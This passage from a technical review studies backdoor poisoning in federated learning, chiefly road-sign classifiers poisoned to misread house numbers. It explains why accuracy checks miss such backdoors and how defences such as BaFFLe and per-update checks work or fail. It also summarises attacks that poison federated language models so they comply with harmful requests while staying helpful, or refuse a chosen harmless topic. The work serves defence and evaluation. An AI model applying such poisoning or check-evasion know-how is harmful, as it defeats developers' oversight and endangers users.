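Honest clients have no house numbers in their data, so their updates don't directly correct the backdoor. These updates can still damage it by accident, because the main task and the backdoor share parameters. Zhang and colleagues describe a backdoor that depends on one parameter. If the main task also uses that parameter, any later round may move it back, so the backdoor's chance of survival shrinks each round. The backdoor has a 37% chance of surviving 100 rounds if the risk of losing it is 1% per round, and a 90% chance if the risk is 0.1%.

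Correctly labelled edge-case examples should remove a backdoor faster, and Wang and colleagues tested this on their five edge-case tasks. The attacker held all, half or a tenth of the edge-case examples, and honest clients held the rest with correct labels. In the image tasks, about 2% of honest clients had such examples when the attacker held half, and about 5% did when the attacker held a tenth. On all five tasks, the attack weakened as honest clients held more of the examples, but it was still fairly strong when they held half.

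This experiment changes two things at once, because every example given to an honest client is taken from the attacker. Some of the weakening at 90% may come from the attacker having few poisoned examples. A cleaner test would keep the attacker's examples fixed and only add correct ones.

House numbers have no correct label, so honest clients could not correct a backdoor in this way unless training included a "none of these" option.

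### How long does a backdoor last after the attacker leaves?

Bagdasaryan and colleagues' backdoors faded gradually after a single malicious round. Like Dao and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues measured a backdoor's lifespan as the number of rounds for which its success rate stays above 50%. In their main experiment, a small network predicted the next word in Reddit posts, and the attacker taught it offensive endings for certain phrases. During the attack, one of the ten clients in each round was malicious, and the server limited the size of updates. The table gives lifespans for the ordinary attack.

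| Rounds of attack | Phrases about nationality | Phrases about skin colour | Phrases about roads in named places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 11 | 17 | 18 |
| 60 | 18 | 25 | 63 |
| 80 | 44 | 78 | 124 |
| 100 | 55 | 108 | 159 |

The longer the attacker stayed, the longer the backdoor lasted. In every row, it lasted longest for the phrases about roads, which are rarer in the honest clients' posts.

Honest data had a larger effect on image classifiers. When the attacker relabelled ordinary images of one class, the backdoor lasted 116 rounds on CIFAR-10 and 943 on CIFAR-100. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to each honest client holding fewer images of the attacked class when there are 100 classes. When the attacker used images of Southwest planes on CIFAR-100, honest clients held almost no related images, and the backdoor faded too slowly for the researchers to measure its lifespan.

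*Neurotoxin* presents a refined attack of the same name that makes backdoors last longer. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, it raised the backdoor's lifespan from 116 to 405 rounds. The researchers also measured how sharply the error on backdoor inputs curves upward when the model's parameters change. The largest curvature was 899 for the ordinary backdoor and 210 for the longer-lived one, which supports the idea that backdoors fade because honest training disturbs the parameters they depend on.

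Malicious updates can leave a temporary backdoor even when they are a tiny fraction of the total. In a run with 100 clients per round, 150 of 300,000 updates were malicious, or one in 2,000. The ordinary backdoor lasted 56 rounds after the attack, and the refined one lasted 154. But the attacker controlled one client in each of 150 consecutive rounds, which is unlikely when the server picks clients at random from a large population.

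Backdoors also faded more slowly in GPT-2, a language model with about 120 million parameters, than in the small network. This fits the idea that spare capacity protects a backdoor, but the two models differ in design as well as size, and the attack began at a different stage of training.

Newer attacks last much longer. In *SPA* (2025), malicious clients attacked an undefended federation for 100 rounds, and the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time some 900 rounds later, when the experiment ended. All but one of the older attacks in the comparison faded quickly. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) removed the malicious clients after 400 rounds on unevenly split CIFAR-10 data, with the FLAME filter running. Its backdoor remained stable for over 1,000 more rounds, while two older ones gradually declined. Both attacks were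 designed to persist, so their durability may not be typical.

If backdoors last longer when honest clients have less related data, one that targets house numbers should be among the longest-lasting, because road-sign datasets contain no house numbers. Xu and colleagues report success rates only from federations in which the malicious clients were still taking part, so we can't tell from them how long the backdoor would last without those clients. To test this, one could remove the malicious clients, continue training on road signs alone, and count the rounds until the share of house numbers labelled "speed limit" returns to that of a clean reference model.

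## Why do accuracy checks on benign test data miss it?

A test set for a traffic-sign classifier contains only traffic signs, so the classifier can label every house number "speed limit" and still get every test image right.

### What test accuracy averages over

Suppose the test inputs come in several kinds, such as stop signs and speed-limit signs. Let $p_j$ be the share of kind $j$ in the distribution that the test set comes from, and $a_j(f)$ the accuracy of classifier $f$ on that kind. The overall accuracy is then

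$$A(f) = \sum_j p_j\, a_j(f).$$

If 60% of the test signs are stop signs, which the classifier gets right 98% of the time, and 40% are speed limit signs, which it gets right 95% of the time, its accuracy is 0.6 × 98% + 0.4 × 95% = 96.8%. The test data contains no house numbers, so how the classifier labels them doesn't affect this result.

If a clean model and a poisoned one give the same answers everywhere outside some set of inputs $B$, their accuracies differ by at most $P(B)$, the probability that a test input falls in $B$. If $B$ contains only OOD inputs, this probability is zero. Collecting more test images doesn't help, because a larger sample from the same distribution only gives a more precise estimate of the same accuracy.

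Rare but genuine inputs do count towards accuracy, but very little. Suppose a certain kind of sign makes up 1 in 10,000. A test set of 10,000 images contains at least one such sign with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{10{,}000} \approx 63\%.$$

A test set of 10,000 examples contains one of these signs on average, so a model that always gets them wrong loses 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. If the model is 92% accurate, that adds one error to about 800.

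With 30,000 test images, the chance of including at least one of the rare signs rises to 95%, but detecting the loss in overall accuracy takes far more images. The standard error of an accuracy $a$ measured on $m$ images is $\sqrt{a(1-a)/m}$, which is 0.27 points for $a = 92\%$ and $m = 10{,}000$. Reducing the standard error to half of the 0.01-point loss would take about 29 million images.

### Did accuracy drop at all?

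Learning to misbehave on house numbers could also change how the model reads road signs, and an accuracy check can detect this side effect if it is large enough.

In the main CIFAR-10 experiment by Xu and colleagues, accuracy was 91.93% without an attack and 91.80% with one. The 0.13-point gap is 13 of the 10,000 test images, or about half the standard error of either figure. An engineer who saw only the second number would have no reason to suspect an attack.

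The standard error is a rough guide here because both models were tested on the same images. The uncertainty in the difference depends on how many images only one of the two models classified correctly, which the published percentages don't show. If the clean model alone was right on 213 images and the poisoned model alone on 200, the net difference of 13 has a standard error of about $\sqrt{413} \approx 20$ images and could easily be chance. If the counts were 23 and 10, the standard error would be about 6 images, and the same difference would be fairly good evidence of a real drop.

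Training also varies with the random seed, which sets things like the starting parameters and the order of the examples, so two otherwise identical runs produce slightly different models. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites Picard's measurement of 50 networks trained on ImageNet, whose accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.1 points and a range of 0.5 points. If the CIFAR-10 federation varied as much, a gap of 0.13 points between two honest runs would be ordinary. Simulations in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) show that variation between seeds raises the amount of evidence needed to call one model better than another.

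Accuracy can even favour the poisoned model. When Xu and colleagues averaged only the honest updates, the resulting model's accuracy was 91.13%, lower than that of the model with the backdoor.

### Checking each update

A server could test every client's update separately before averaging. Bhagoji and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a test that a stealthy attacker would have to pass. For each client $i$, the server builds one model from that client's update alone and another from everyone else's updates. It flags the client if

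$$A(\text{others' updates}) - A(\text{update } i \text{ alone}) \ge \gamma_t,$$

where $A$ is accuracy on validation data and $\gamma_t$ is a threshold that the server sets for round $t$. A low threshold leads to false accusations, because honest clients' data differ.

Bhagoji and colleagues tried the check on a classifier of clothing pictures with ten clients, one of them malicious. The malicious client tried to make the global model label one picture of a sandal "sneaker". Its plain attack worked, and the global model still reached good accuracy, but the check could flag the malicious update in every round. The client had trained only on the wrong label and then scaled up its update, so a model built from that update alone classified clothes poorly. A refined attack that also took accuracy into account passed the check in most rounds.

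One mislabelled sandal has almost no effect on validation accuracy, so the check detected the attack's side effects on ordinary answers. The clients in the OOD attack train on genuine images along with the house numbers, so their updates would probably do much less of this damage. Secure aggregation would make the check impossible.

### Checking each class or each client's data

Accuracy by class is more sensitive to rare inputs. If the rare sign belongs to a class that makes up a tenth of the data, it is 1 in 1,000 within that class, and total failure on it lowers class accuracy by 0.1 points. But with only 1,000 test images in the class, the standard error is about 0.86 points. Relative to the noise, the loss is about three times as large as it was for overall accuracy, but still far too small to notice. House numbers belong to none of the classes, so their weight is still zero.

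*BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) has clients check the global model on their own private data. In each round, the server sends the new model and a series of recently accepted ones to ten randomly chosen clients. For each class, a client measures how many of its images of that class each model gets wrong and how many other images the model wrongly assigns to that class. The client votes against the new model if the latest change in these error rates is an outlier compared with earlier changes. The server discards the new model if enough clients object. This works with secure aggregation because nobody has to inspect individual updates.

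The main test used the backdoor that makes a model label cars in front of a striped wall "bird". One client planted it by replacing the global model in a single round. The clients that checked the model had no images of such cars, but with a history of 20 changes and a threshold of five votes, they caught every attack on CIFAR-10. They wrongly rejected 2% to 3% of clean models. The server, checking alone on its own share of the data, also caught every attack but rejected 11% to 19% of clean models.

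These results show that a check can detect a backdoor even if its test data contains no backdoor inputs, provided the attack changes the model's answers on ordinary inputs enough. Andreina and colleagues expected a new backdoor to raise the error rate of one or a few classes. They also tested an attacker who tuned the update to pass the check on the attacker's own data. When only the clients checked, they missed 11% of these updates under one of three data splits and none under the other two. An attacker can't easily predict how a model will behave on other clients' private data.

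The same check probably would not detect a house-number backdoor. The striped-wall attack abruptly changed the label of genuine cars. Malicious clients that poison the model with house numbers over many rounds could cause much smaller changes from one round to the next, and the recent models used for comparison would already contain part of the backdoor. Xu and colleagues did not test BaFFLe.

If honest clients hold the attacked inputs with correct labels, an accuracy check on their data can detect the attack. For example, if 20 of a client's 100 test images show Southwest planes, a model that calls all of those planes trucks loses 20 points of accuracy on that client's data. But combining the clients' votes can hide the problem again. If 5% of clients have such images, a random group of ten includes at least one of these clients 40% of the time, but includes five or more in fewer than one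 round in 10,000. A rule that requires five votes to reject a model would therefore almost always overrule the clients whose data reveals the fault.

Wang and colleagues avoided this by dividing the lowest accuracy on any client's data by the highest. In one test, an honest client held 588 extra pictures of planes from WOW, another airline. The Krum filter rejected that client's updates along with the attacker's, and the resulting model could not recognise the WOW planes. This made the ratio low, although those planes mattered to only one of 91 honest clients.

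None of this works for house numbers, because a client can't compute accuracy on images that have no correct label.

### Equal scores without an attacker

Even without an attacker, training can produce models that score the same on test data but behave differently on other kinds of input. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. The model it returns depends on arbitrary choices such as the random seed.

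Fifty image classifiers trained on ImageNet, differing only in their random seed, averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on the ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on the altered ones. On average, two of the models gave different answers for 16% of the ordinary images and 51% of the images in ObjectNet, a collection of familiar objects in unusual settings.

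Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) report a more extreme result in speech recognition in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*. They adapted a speech model on 460 hours of audiobook recordings six times, each with a different random seed. They then measured the word error rate, which is roughly the number of wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words spoken. On held-out audiobooks, the six models were within 0.04 points of one another. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings from volunteers, they were up to 8.57 points apart, and the best model on audiobooks was the worst. All six started from the same parameters, so the differences came from later randomness, such as the order of the training examples.

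Ginjala and colleagues found that with 960 hours of more varied training data, the seed had less influence on most of the gaps they measured between groups of speakers, but it still mattered. In a larger model with three seeds, the spreads were 0.06 and 2.66 points.

In these experiments, training can produce many equally accurate models, and which one it produces depends partly on chance. An attacker who adds house numbers labelled "speed limit" to the training data also influences the result. The model the attacker wants is as accurate on benign test data as the others, so an accuracy check can't tell them apart. Two honest runs can also differ a great deal on unfamiliar inputs, so comparing a model with a single clean one is an imperfect test.

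### Is finding a backdoor computationally hard?

Wang and colleagues give two theoretical reasons to doubt that a defender could find a backdoor by searching all possible inputs instead of sampling test images.

The first proposition concerns a defender who has the trained network $f$ and a function $g$ that gives the correct output for every input. Deciding whether $f$ and $g$ agree on all inputs with values between 0 and 1 is NP-hard, so no efficient method can do it for every network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

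The proof uses 3-SAT, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C" can all be true at once. Wang and colleagues convert any such list into a small network $f$ with one input per variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. If the conditions can't all be true at once, the network outputs zero everywhere. Otherwise, it outputs 1 for any combination of values that satisfies them all. Let $g$ be zero everywhere. An input on which $f$ and $g$ differ then corresponds to a backdoor, so deciding whether a backdoor exists solves the original problem. With 100 variables, there are about $10^{30}$ combinations to try.

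The second proposition concerns gradient-based searches, which repeatedly adjust an input in the direction that changes the network's output fastest. Wang and colleagues argue that if inputs are spread uniformly over $[0,1]^n$, two networks can be identical except in a region so small that a search will almost certainly start outside it. Outside that region, the networks have the same outputs and gradients, so the gradients can't guide the search towards it.

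The printed proof contains a slip. Its region consists of inputs whose average value is at least 1/2, and half of all inputs satisfy that. Raising the threshold to 3/4 repairs the argument. Let one network output zero everywhere and the other output

$$\max\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i - \frac{3}{4},\; 0\right).$$

They differ only where the average exceeds 3/4. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent values is likely to stray from its mean, this has probability at most $e^{-n/8}$. A CIFAR-10-sized colour image has $n = 3{,}072$ values, so the bound is below $10^{-166}$.

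Neither result rules out useful tests. NP-hardness means that no efficient method works on every network, including ones built to encode difficult puzzles, but not every network is difficult. Software routinely solves very large 3-SAT problems that arise in practice. A defender also rarely needs to know whether two functions agree everywhere. They can use a small set of photographs to check something much narrower, such as whether a model labels most house numbers "speed limit".

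The second proposition covers searches that start from random values, in networks that are completely flat outside the hidden region. But the images in that region can be a tiny fraction of all possible images and still be easy to obtain. Random pixels would practically never form a house number, for example, but anyone can photograph one. The defender's harder problem is thinking to test house numbers.

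### Language models that stay helpful and become less safe

Developers check language models in a similar way, by scoring their answers to ordinary questions. Federated instruction tuning trains a shared language model on clients' examples of requests and good responses. Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, tested whether malicious clients could make such a model comply with harmful requests while it stayed useful for everything else.

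The experiments started from the pre-trained version of Llama 2 with seven billion parameters. Seven honest clients held ordinary conversations from either LMSYS-Chat or WildChat. Three malicious clients held harmful requests paired with answers that complied, either from the BeaverTails dataset or generated by another language model. Each client had 500 examples, and the server picked three clients in each of 100 rounds.

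To measure safety, Ye and colleagues gave the model harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark and had a second language model judge whether each response was safe. To measure helpfulness, they used the first-turn score on MT-Bench, which rates answers to ordinary questions out of 10. In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on the newer eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The table shows their results with 20% malicious clients next to those of Ye and colleagues with 30%. In each pair, the first number is without an attack and the second is with one.

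| Model | Honest data | Malicious data | Safe responses (%) | Helpfulness (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | LMSYS-Chat | BeaverTails | 66.2 → 26.0 | 4.19 → 4.14 |
| Llama 2 | LMSYS-Chat | Generated | 66.2 → 11.4 | 4.19 → 4.19 |
| Llama 2 | WildChat | BeaverTails | 43.3 → 12.3 | 4.75 → 4.54 |
| Llama 2 | WildChat | Generated | 43.3 → 5.8 | 4.75 → 4.40 |
| Llama 3.1 | LMSYS-Chat | BeaverTails | 75.8 → 20.8 | 2.72 → 3.18 |
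| Llama 3.1 | LMSYS-Chat | Generated | 75.8 → 16.0 | 2.90 → 2.88 |
| Llama 3.1 | WildChat | BeaverTails | 53.9 → 10.6 | 4.17 → 3.78 |
| Llama 3.1 | WildChat | Generated | 52.7 → 6.5 | 4.16 → 3.93 |

Safety fell by 31 to 60 percentage points, while helpfulness changed by less than half a point, and in one case the attacked model scored noticeably higher. The benchmark is also noisy. Tao and colleagues give two scores, 2.72 and 2.90, for Llama 3.1 trained on LMSYS-Chat without malicious clients, a difference of 0.18 points. Still, all four WildChat scores fell, by 0.21 to 0.39 points, so the attack may cause a small loss of helpfulness that a careful developer could notice.

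Ye and colleagues suggest that the attack does little damage to ordinary answers because complying with a harmful request, like answering a normal one, means responding directly and in detail. They also compared the directions of the clients' updates and found no clear grouping. Tao and colleagues, however, could separate malicious updates from honest ones with a classifier trained on labelled examples of both.

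Harmful requests are only partly out-of-distribution (OOD) for the honest clients. Ye and colleagues allow honest data to include harmful requests with harmless responses, and the tuned model's behaviour suggests that some of the conversations contained refusals. Without an attack, it responded safely to 43% to 66% of harmful requests, even though it started from a pre-trained model rather than a finished assistant. A harmful request also has a right answer, which is to refuse, so it is more like a rare but genuine sign than a house number. It is strictly OOD only if the honest clients' data contain no such requests. In either case, the helpfulness score misses the attack because it is based on answers to ordinary questions.

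A developer can make this attack obvious by adding a safety benchmark, as both studies did, but other attacks could target something that neither benchmark covers. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), malicious clients trained a federated language model to refuse requests about a topic of their choice. Refusals raise the score on a benchmark of harmful requests, so a model that also refuses to discuss one harmless topic can still score well.

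## How should misbehaviour on unfamiliar inputs be measured?

None of a traffic-sign classifier's classes is a correct label for a house number, so evaluators have to decide what counts as good behaviour before they can measure misbehaviour.

### Guessing, doubting or refusing

Xu and colleagues say that a well-defended model should ideally make random guesses on OOD inputs. With ten classes, each class would get about 10% of those inputs. This standard is useful for studying backdoors, because a model that spreads its labels evenly doesn't favour the attacker's class. It is less useful for judging safety, since a car that reads a tenth of all house numbers as stop signs is still dangerous.

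Another standard is low confidence, meaning that the model still returns a label but gives no class a high probability. With $K$ classes, the lowest possible confidence is $1/K$. In *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues (2025) assume that a clean model's confidence on OOD inputs is close to this minimum. For a CIFAR-10 classifier the minimum is 10%, but Hein and colleagues measured an average confidence of 80% on photographs of house numbers. The minimum is therefore an ideal rather than a realistic baseline.

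The third standard is refusal. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) describes classifiers that return "reject" instead of a label for OOD inputs and for familiar inputs that are too noisy to classify. The system can then pass the input to a human expert, as *Know When to Abstain* (2025) suggests, or a car can report no sign.

A classifier that refuses everything would handle house numbers perfectly and be useless. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) therefore states the goal as

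$$\min_r\; P_{\text{out}}\big(r(x) = 0\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad P_{\text{in}}\big(r(x) = 1\big) \le b,$$

where $r(x) = 1$ means that the system refuses input $x$, and $P_{\text{out}}$ and $P_{\text{in}}$ are probabilities over OOD and in-distribution inputs. The system should accept as few OOD inputs as possible while refusing at most a share $b$ of familiar ones. If it refuses whenever confidence falls below a threshold, and $b$ is 5%, the lowest share of OOD inputs it can accept is FPR95.

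A model can meet one standard and fail another. Suppose it labels a third of the house numbers "speed limit", a third "stop" and a third "yield", with 99% confidence each time. Its labels are evenly spread, but a confidence threshold would flag none of them. If another model labels every house number "speed limit" with 34% confidence, its labels are as uneven as possible, yet a threshold would flag them all.

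Refusal is the closest of the three to what users need, provided the system can act on it. An attacker's control over the answers is a separate matter, which researchers usually measure by attack success rate.

### Attack success rate needs a baseline

Let $O$ be a set of $n$ test inputs of the attacker's chosen kind, and $t$ the target class. The attack success rate of a model $f$ is

$$\text{ASR}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x \in O} \mathbf{1}\big[f \text{ assigns } x \text{ to } t\big],$$

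where the bracket counts as 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. This includes inputs that a clean model would also have assigned to $t$. Subtracting the clean reference model's rate gives the excess rate:

$$\text{excess} = \text{ASR}(f_{\text{poisoned}}) - \text{ASR}(f_{\text{clean}}).$$

*Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022) introduced almost the same measure for language models, after finding that the trigger did not cause most of the errors that counted as successes for some stealthy attacks. That version takes the absolute value of the difference, but keeping the sign is more informative because a negative excess means that the model chooses the target class less often than a clean model does.

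The table applies the calculation to Xu and colleagues' results under plain averaging, with handwritten digits as the OOD inputs. All rates are percentages.

| Main task | Federation | Clean reference | Poisoned | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 clients, 20% malicious | 5.86 | 99.03 | 93.17 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 clients, 45% malicious | 10.42 | 99.96 | 89.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 clients, even data | 10.18 | 99.92 | 89.74 |
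| CIFAR-10 | 100 clients, uneven data | 4.57 | 100.00 | 95.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 clients, 20% malicious | 0.00 | 97.63 | 97.63 |

The attack accounts for nearly all of the success in every row. The baseline matters more for intermediate rates. Road-sign classifiers poisoned with clothing pictures assigned 12.4% of those pictures to the target class under Multi-Krum and 24.5% under FLAME. In the run with BNGuard, which let through no malicious updates, the rate was only 2.3%. The other two rates are about 10 and 22 percentage points higher, so both models had probably learned part of the backdoor, even though their rates may look like harmless guessing.

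Once a defence has brought the rate down to the clean level, reducing it further is not an improvement. A CIFAR-10 classifier protected by BNGuard assigned 9.9% of clothing pictures and 0.1% of house numbers to the target class. Neither figure suggests a backdoor, and the difference may only reflect which classes the model happens to associate with clothing and house numbers.

### Which class, and which clean model?

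The clean rate of 0% on CIFAR-100 means that the clean model assigned none of the digits to the target class. If the attacker had picked a class that the clean model favoured, the clean rate could have been far above the 1% expected from guessing evenly among the 100 classes, and the raw success rate would have included the model's own bias as well as the attack's effect. Xu and colleagues don't name the target class, and their results don't show how the excess would change with a different target.

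Berta, Danner and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, dealt with this problem by excluding from their poison the kind of OOD image that most strongly activated the target class in a clean model. This choice partly explains why the attack success rate on their clean models was about chance level.

Some triggers work well even on clean models. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) tested image changes calculated to make a neural network assign images to the target class. Changes calculated with one network fooled a clean classifier 41% of the time and a poisoned one 82% of the time. With another network, the rates were 76% and 97%. Poisoning therefore added 41 points to the first attack's success rate but only 21 to the second's, even though the second had the higher final rate.

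The excess can also mislead, because a high clean rate leaves less room for an increase. From a clean rate of 76%, poisoning added 21 of the 24 possible points, or 86%. From a clean rate of 41%, it added 41 of 59, or 69%. It is best to publish both the clean and poisoned rates so that readers can calculate either the excess or its share of the possible increase.

The clean model would be a fairer reference if the malicious clients took part in its training honestly. Xu and colleagues left them out, so at a 45% attacker share their clean model learned from just over half of the data. They did run a federation in which every client trained honestly, but reported only its accuracy. The missing data may have contributed to the spread in clean rates on CIFAR-10, from 4.6% to 10.4%, although single runs also differ by chance.

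### What a single rate hides

A server operator who suspects an attack doesn't know the target class and so can't compute an attack success rate. The operator can instead draw a histogram of the labels that the model gives to a set of OOD inputs. If $q_j$ is the share that the model assigns to class $j$, and $c_j$ is the average share in clean reference models, then

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{K} |q_j - c_j|$$

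is the share of answers that have moved between classes. For example, if clean models label house numbers "speed limit", "stop" and "yield" in the proportions 40%, 30% and 30%, and the new model's proportions are 90%, 5% and 5%, then $D$ is 50%. The 50-point rise in "speed limit" identifies the likely target class.

Berta and colleagues made such counts for centrally trained classifiers. One set of CIFAR-10 models consisted of 14 clean models and 14 poisoned models that had each learned to assign one group of related CIFAR-100 classes to a target class. The researchers tested all 28 on the rest of CIFAR-100. The clean models assigned far more OOD images to some classes than to others, as Li and colleagues also saw in federated clients. In many of the poisoned models, the target class attracted OOD images in general, not just those of the kind used as poison.

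This suggests that an OOD backdoor can extend to kinds of images that weren't used for poisoning, at least in central training. A model poisoned with house numbers might also label trees "speed limit", so an operator who tested only trees could still notice. But in the CIFAR-10 experiment, the poison and test images both came from CIFAR-100, so the effect may be weaker between less similar kinds of images.

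Histograms leave out confidence, but a system with a refusal threshold acts on an answer only if the model is confident enough. *Confidence Matters* (2022) found that models with effective backdoors were significantly more confident on most poisoned inputs than on clean ones, for all five attacks it examined. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) counted an answer towards attack success only if its probability was above 0.85, because face-recognition systems often require a minimum confidence. Otherwise, it treated the model as "not sure". An attack that changes many labels but leaves the model's confidence in them below the threshold would do little harm to such a system.

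An attack can also raise the confidence without changing the labels. In an invented example, a classifier has five classes of road sign, and its confidence on four genuine signs is 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 before and after poisoning. The table shows its answers to five house numbers.

| House number | Label, before and after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Speed limit (target class) | 0.70 | 0.98 |
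| 27 | Stop | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| 31 | Yield | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| 48 | No entry | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 60 | Roadworks | 0.40 | 0.92 |

Attack success is 20% both before and after poisoning, the rate expected from even guessing, so the excess is zero and the histogram is unchanged. But before poisoning, every genuine sign had higher confidence than every house number, so the AUROC was 100%. Afterwards, the sign has higher confidence in only seven of the 20 pairs of a sign and a house number, so the AUROC is 35%. A threshold of 0.85, which keeps all four signs, rejected every house number before poisoning and accepts every one afterwards. The car would start detecting five signs that don't exist, and only comparing confidence, AUROC or FPR95 before and after poisoning would reveal the change.

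### An attack on the ability to recognise unfamiliar inputs

Taghavi and Mirzaei (2024), in *Backdooring Outlier Detection Methods*, designed an attack called BATOD that targets a model's ability to tell unfamiliar images from familiar ones. They used centrally trained image classifiers and an attacker with access to 10% of the training data. The attacker teaches the model to react to faint patterns, which someone must later add to the images. One type of pattern makes the model confident about unfamiliar images, so they pass as familiar. The other makes it unsure about familiar images, so they look unfamiliar, and is designed to leave their predicted labels unchanged.

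The table gives AUROC in per cent for BATOD and for BadNets, the ordinary backdoor with a visible patch. "With trigger" means the test images contain the attack's pattern or patch.

| Familiar images | BadNets, no trigger | BadNets, with trigger | BATOD, no trigger | BATOD, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in street scenes | 79.8 | 55.3 | 84.1 | 2.3 |
| Faces of public figures | 95.0 | 52.2 | 97.9 | 2.7 |
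| Brain scans | 92.3 | 50.8 | 95.3 | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.6 | 60.3 | 90.3 | 7.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.2 | 59.6 | 90.5 | 9.3 |

An AUROC of 2.3% means that the model was more confident about the unfamiliar image than the familiar one in about 98% of pairs. On street scenes, the AUROC varied by only 0.1 points over ten runs. The patterns also lowered classification accuracy on street scenes from 90.5% to 79.3%.

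Taghavi and Mirzaei also tested seven defences that try to remove backdoors. None raised BATOD's AUROC with triggers above 16.3% on any of the five tasks. However, in a further test on a vision transformer, a different type of network, one defence that prunes suspicious neurons raised it to about 50%.

They conclude that existing backdoors do not significantly affect the recognition of unfamiliar inputs. Their figures support this only for images without triggers. With triggers, nine ordinary backdoors lowered AUROC to between 37% and 68%, close to guessing, in all but one case. This would be expected if a patch makes the model confident in the target class whatever else the image shows. The tables also lack a clean model for comparison, so they don't show how much the ordinary backdoors reduce recognition even without triggers.

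Other work has attacked similar abilities outside federated learning. In *Uncertainty is Fragile* (2024), a trigger in the prompt makes a language model spread its probabilities over the possible answers without changing its top answer. In *BadSAD* (2024), an attacker who controls all of the training makes an anomaly detector accept abnormal images that contain a trigger, while it still catches abnormal images without one.

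Nobody appears to have published a federated version of BATOD. Federated studies of OOD recognition, such as those by Liao and colleagues and Huang and colleagues, report AUROC and FPR95 but don't include malicious clients. Xu and colleagues do include them, but report neither measure. Their backdoor probably lowers AUROC on the kind of image used as poison, but the size of the drop is unknown.

### Which unfamiliar images to test

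Researchers call an OOD test set near or far depending on how closely it resembles the main task. For CIFAR-10, *OODD* (2025) lists CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, another collection of small photographs, as near. It lists handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes as far. The digits and house numbers that Xu and colleagues used are therefore far from CIFAR-10.

Testing a detector only on images very different from its training data can make it look much better than it is. In *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), a detector for CIFAR-10 had a perfect FPR95 of 0% on handwritten digits but 37% on CIFAR-100 images.

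Near images aren't always harder. For ordinary classifiers with a plain confidence threshold, *AOE* (2026) reports an FPR95 of 48% for near images and 32% for far ones on CIFAR-10, but 55% for near and 59% for far on CIFAR-100. The near figure for CIFAR-10 had a spread of 3.9 points, so a change of a few points after a training round is weak evidence of poisoning.

The choice of images also affects how well a test finds backdoors, and the best choice apparently depends on the model's main task. Mirzaei and colleagues measured how far small changes to OOD images could raise a model's confidence, and flagged models where the rise was unusually large compared with that in a clean model. They tested clean models and models with eight kinds of backdoor, all trained centrally. For CIFAR-10 models, the method was right 79% of the time with clothing pictures, 83% with house numbers and 97% with distorted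 photographs from STL-10, a dataset that resembles CIFAR-10. For models that read handwritten digits, it was right 95% of the time with clothing pictures and only 71% with STL-10.

*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends OOD data that represent what the model could meet in the real world, which for a car means house numbers, trees and shop windows. It also suggests holding a class out of training as a near-OOD test set. In a federation, every client would have to leave out the same class, and malicious clients might not comply. Photographs of foreign road signs would be a simpler choice.

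*OpenMIBOOD* (2025) provides OOD benchmarks for medical imaging. It also reports precision and recall, because AUROC does not depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose 10 of 1,000 scans are unfamiliar, and a threshold keeps 95% of the familiar scans and catches half of the unfamiliar ones. It rejects about 50 familiar scans and five unfamiliar ones. Only about 9% of the rejected scans are unfamiliar, so doctors may soon ignore the warnings.

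Researchers who know the poison should test both the kind of image the attacker chose and other kinds to find out how broad the backdoor is. The 2017 study of face recognition similarly measured how often the attack succeeded with a "wrong key", a trigger other than the attacker's, which ideally should never work. An operator doesn't know which kind of image the attacker chose, so they can only make the test set varied.

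### Where an operator can get a clean model

Researchers can leave the malicious clients out of a simulation, but an operator doesn't know which clients are malicious. Berta and colleagues consider an easier case, in which a consumer-protection authority asks a company to train a model on the authority's own data. The authority knows the training procedure, so it can train clean and poisoned models itself and check which ones the company's model resembles.

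Even ordinary test images can reveal a backdoor when one compares the models' class scores and not just their accuracy. In tests on normally trained CIFAR-10 models, the poisoned models were as accurate as the clean ones, but the share of poisoned models that this method caught was 86 percentage points higher than the share of clean ones it wrongly flagged.

A federation's operator can come close to this by training reference models on public data or on data from trusted staff. This is practical for road signs but harder for medical scans. The reference models will also differ from the global model because they were trained on different data, and that difference could be mistaken for poisoning.

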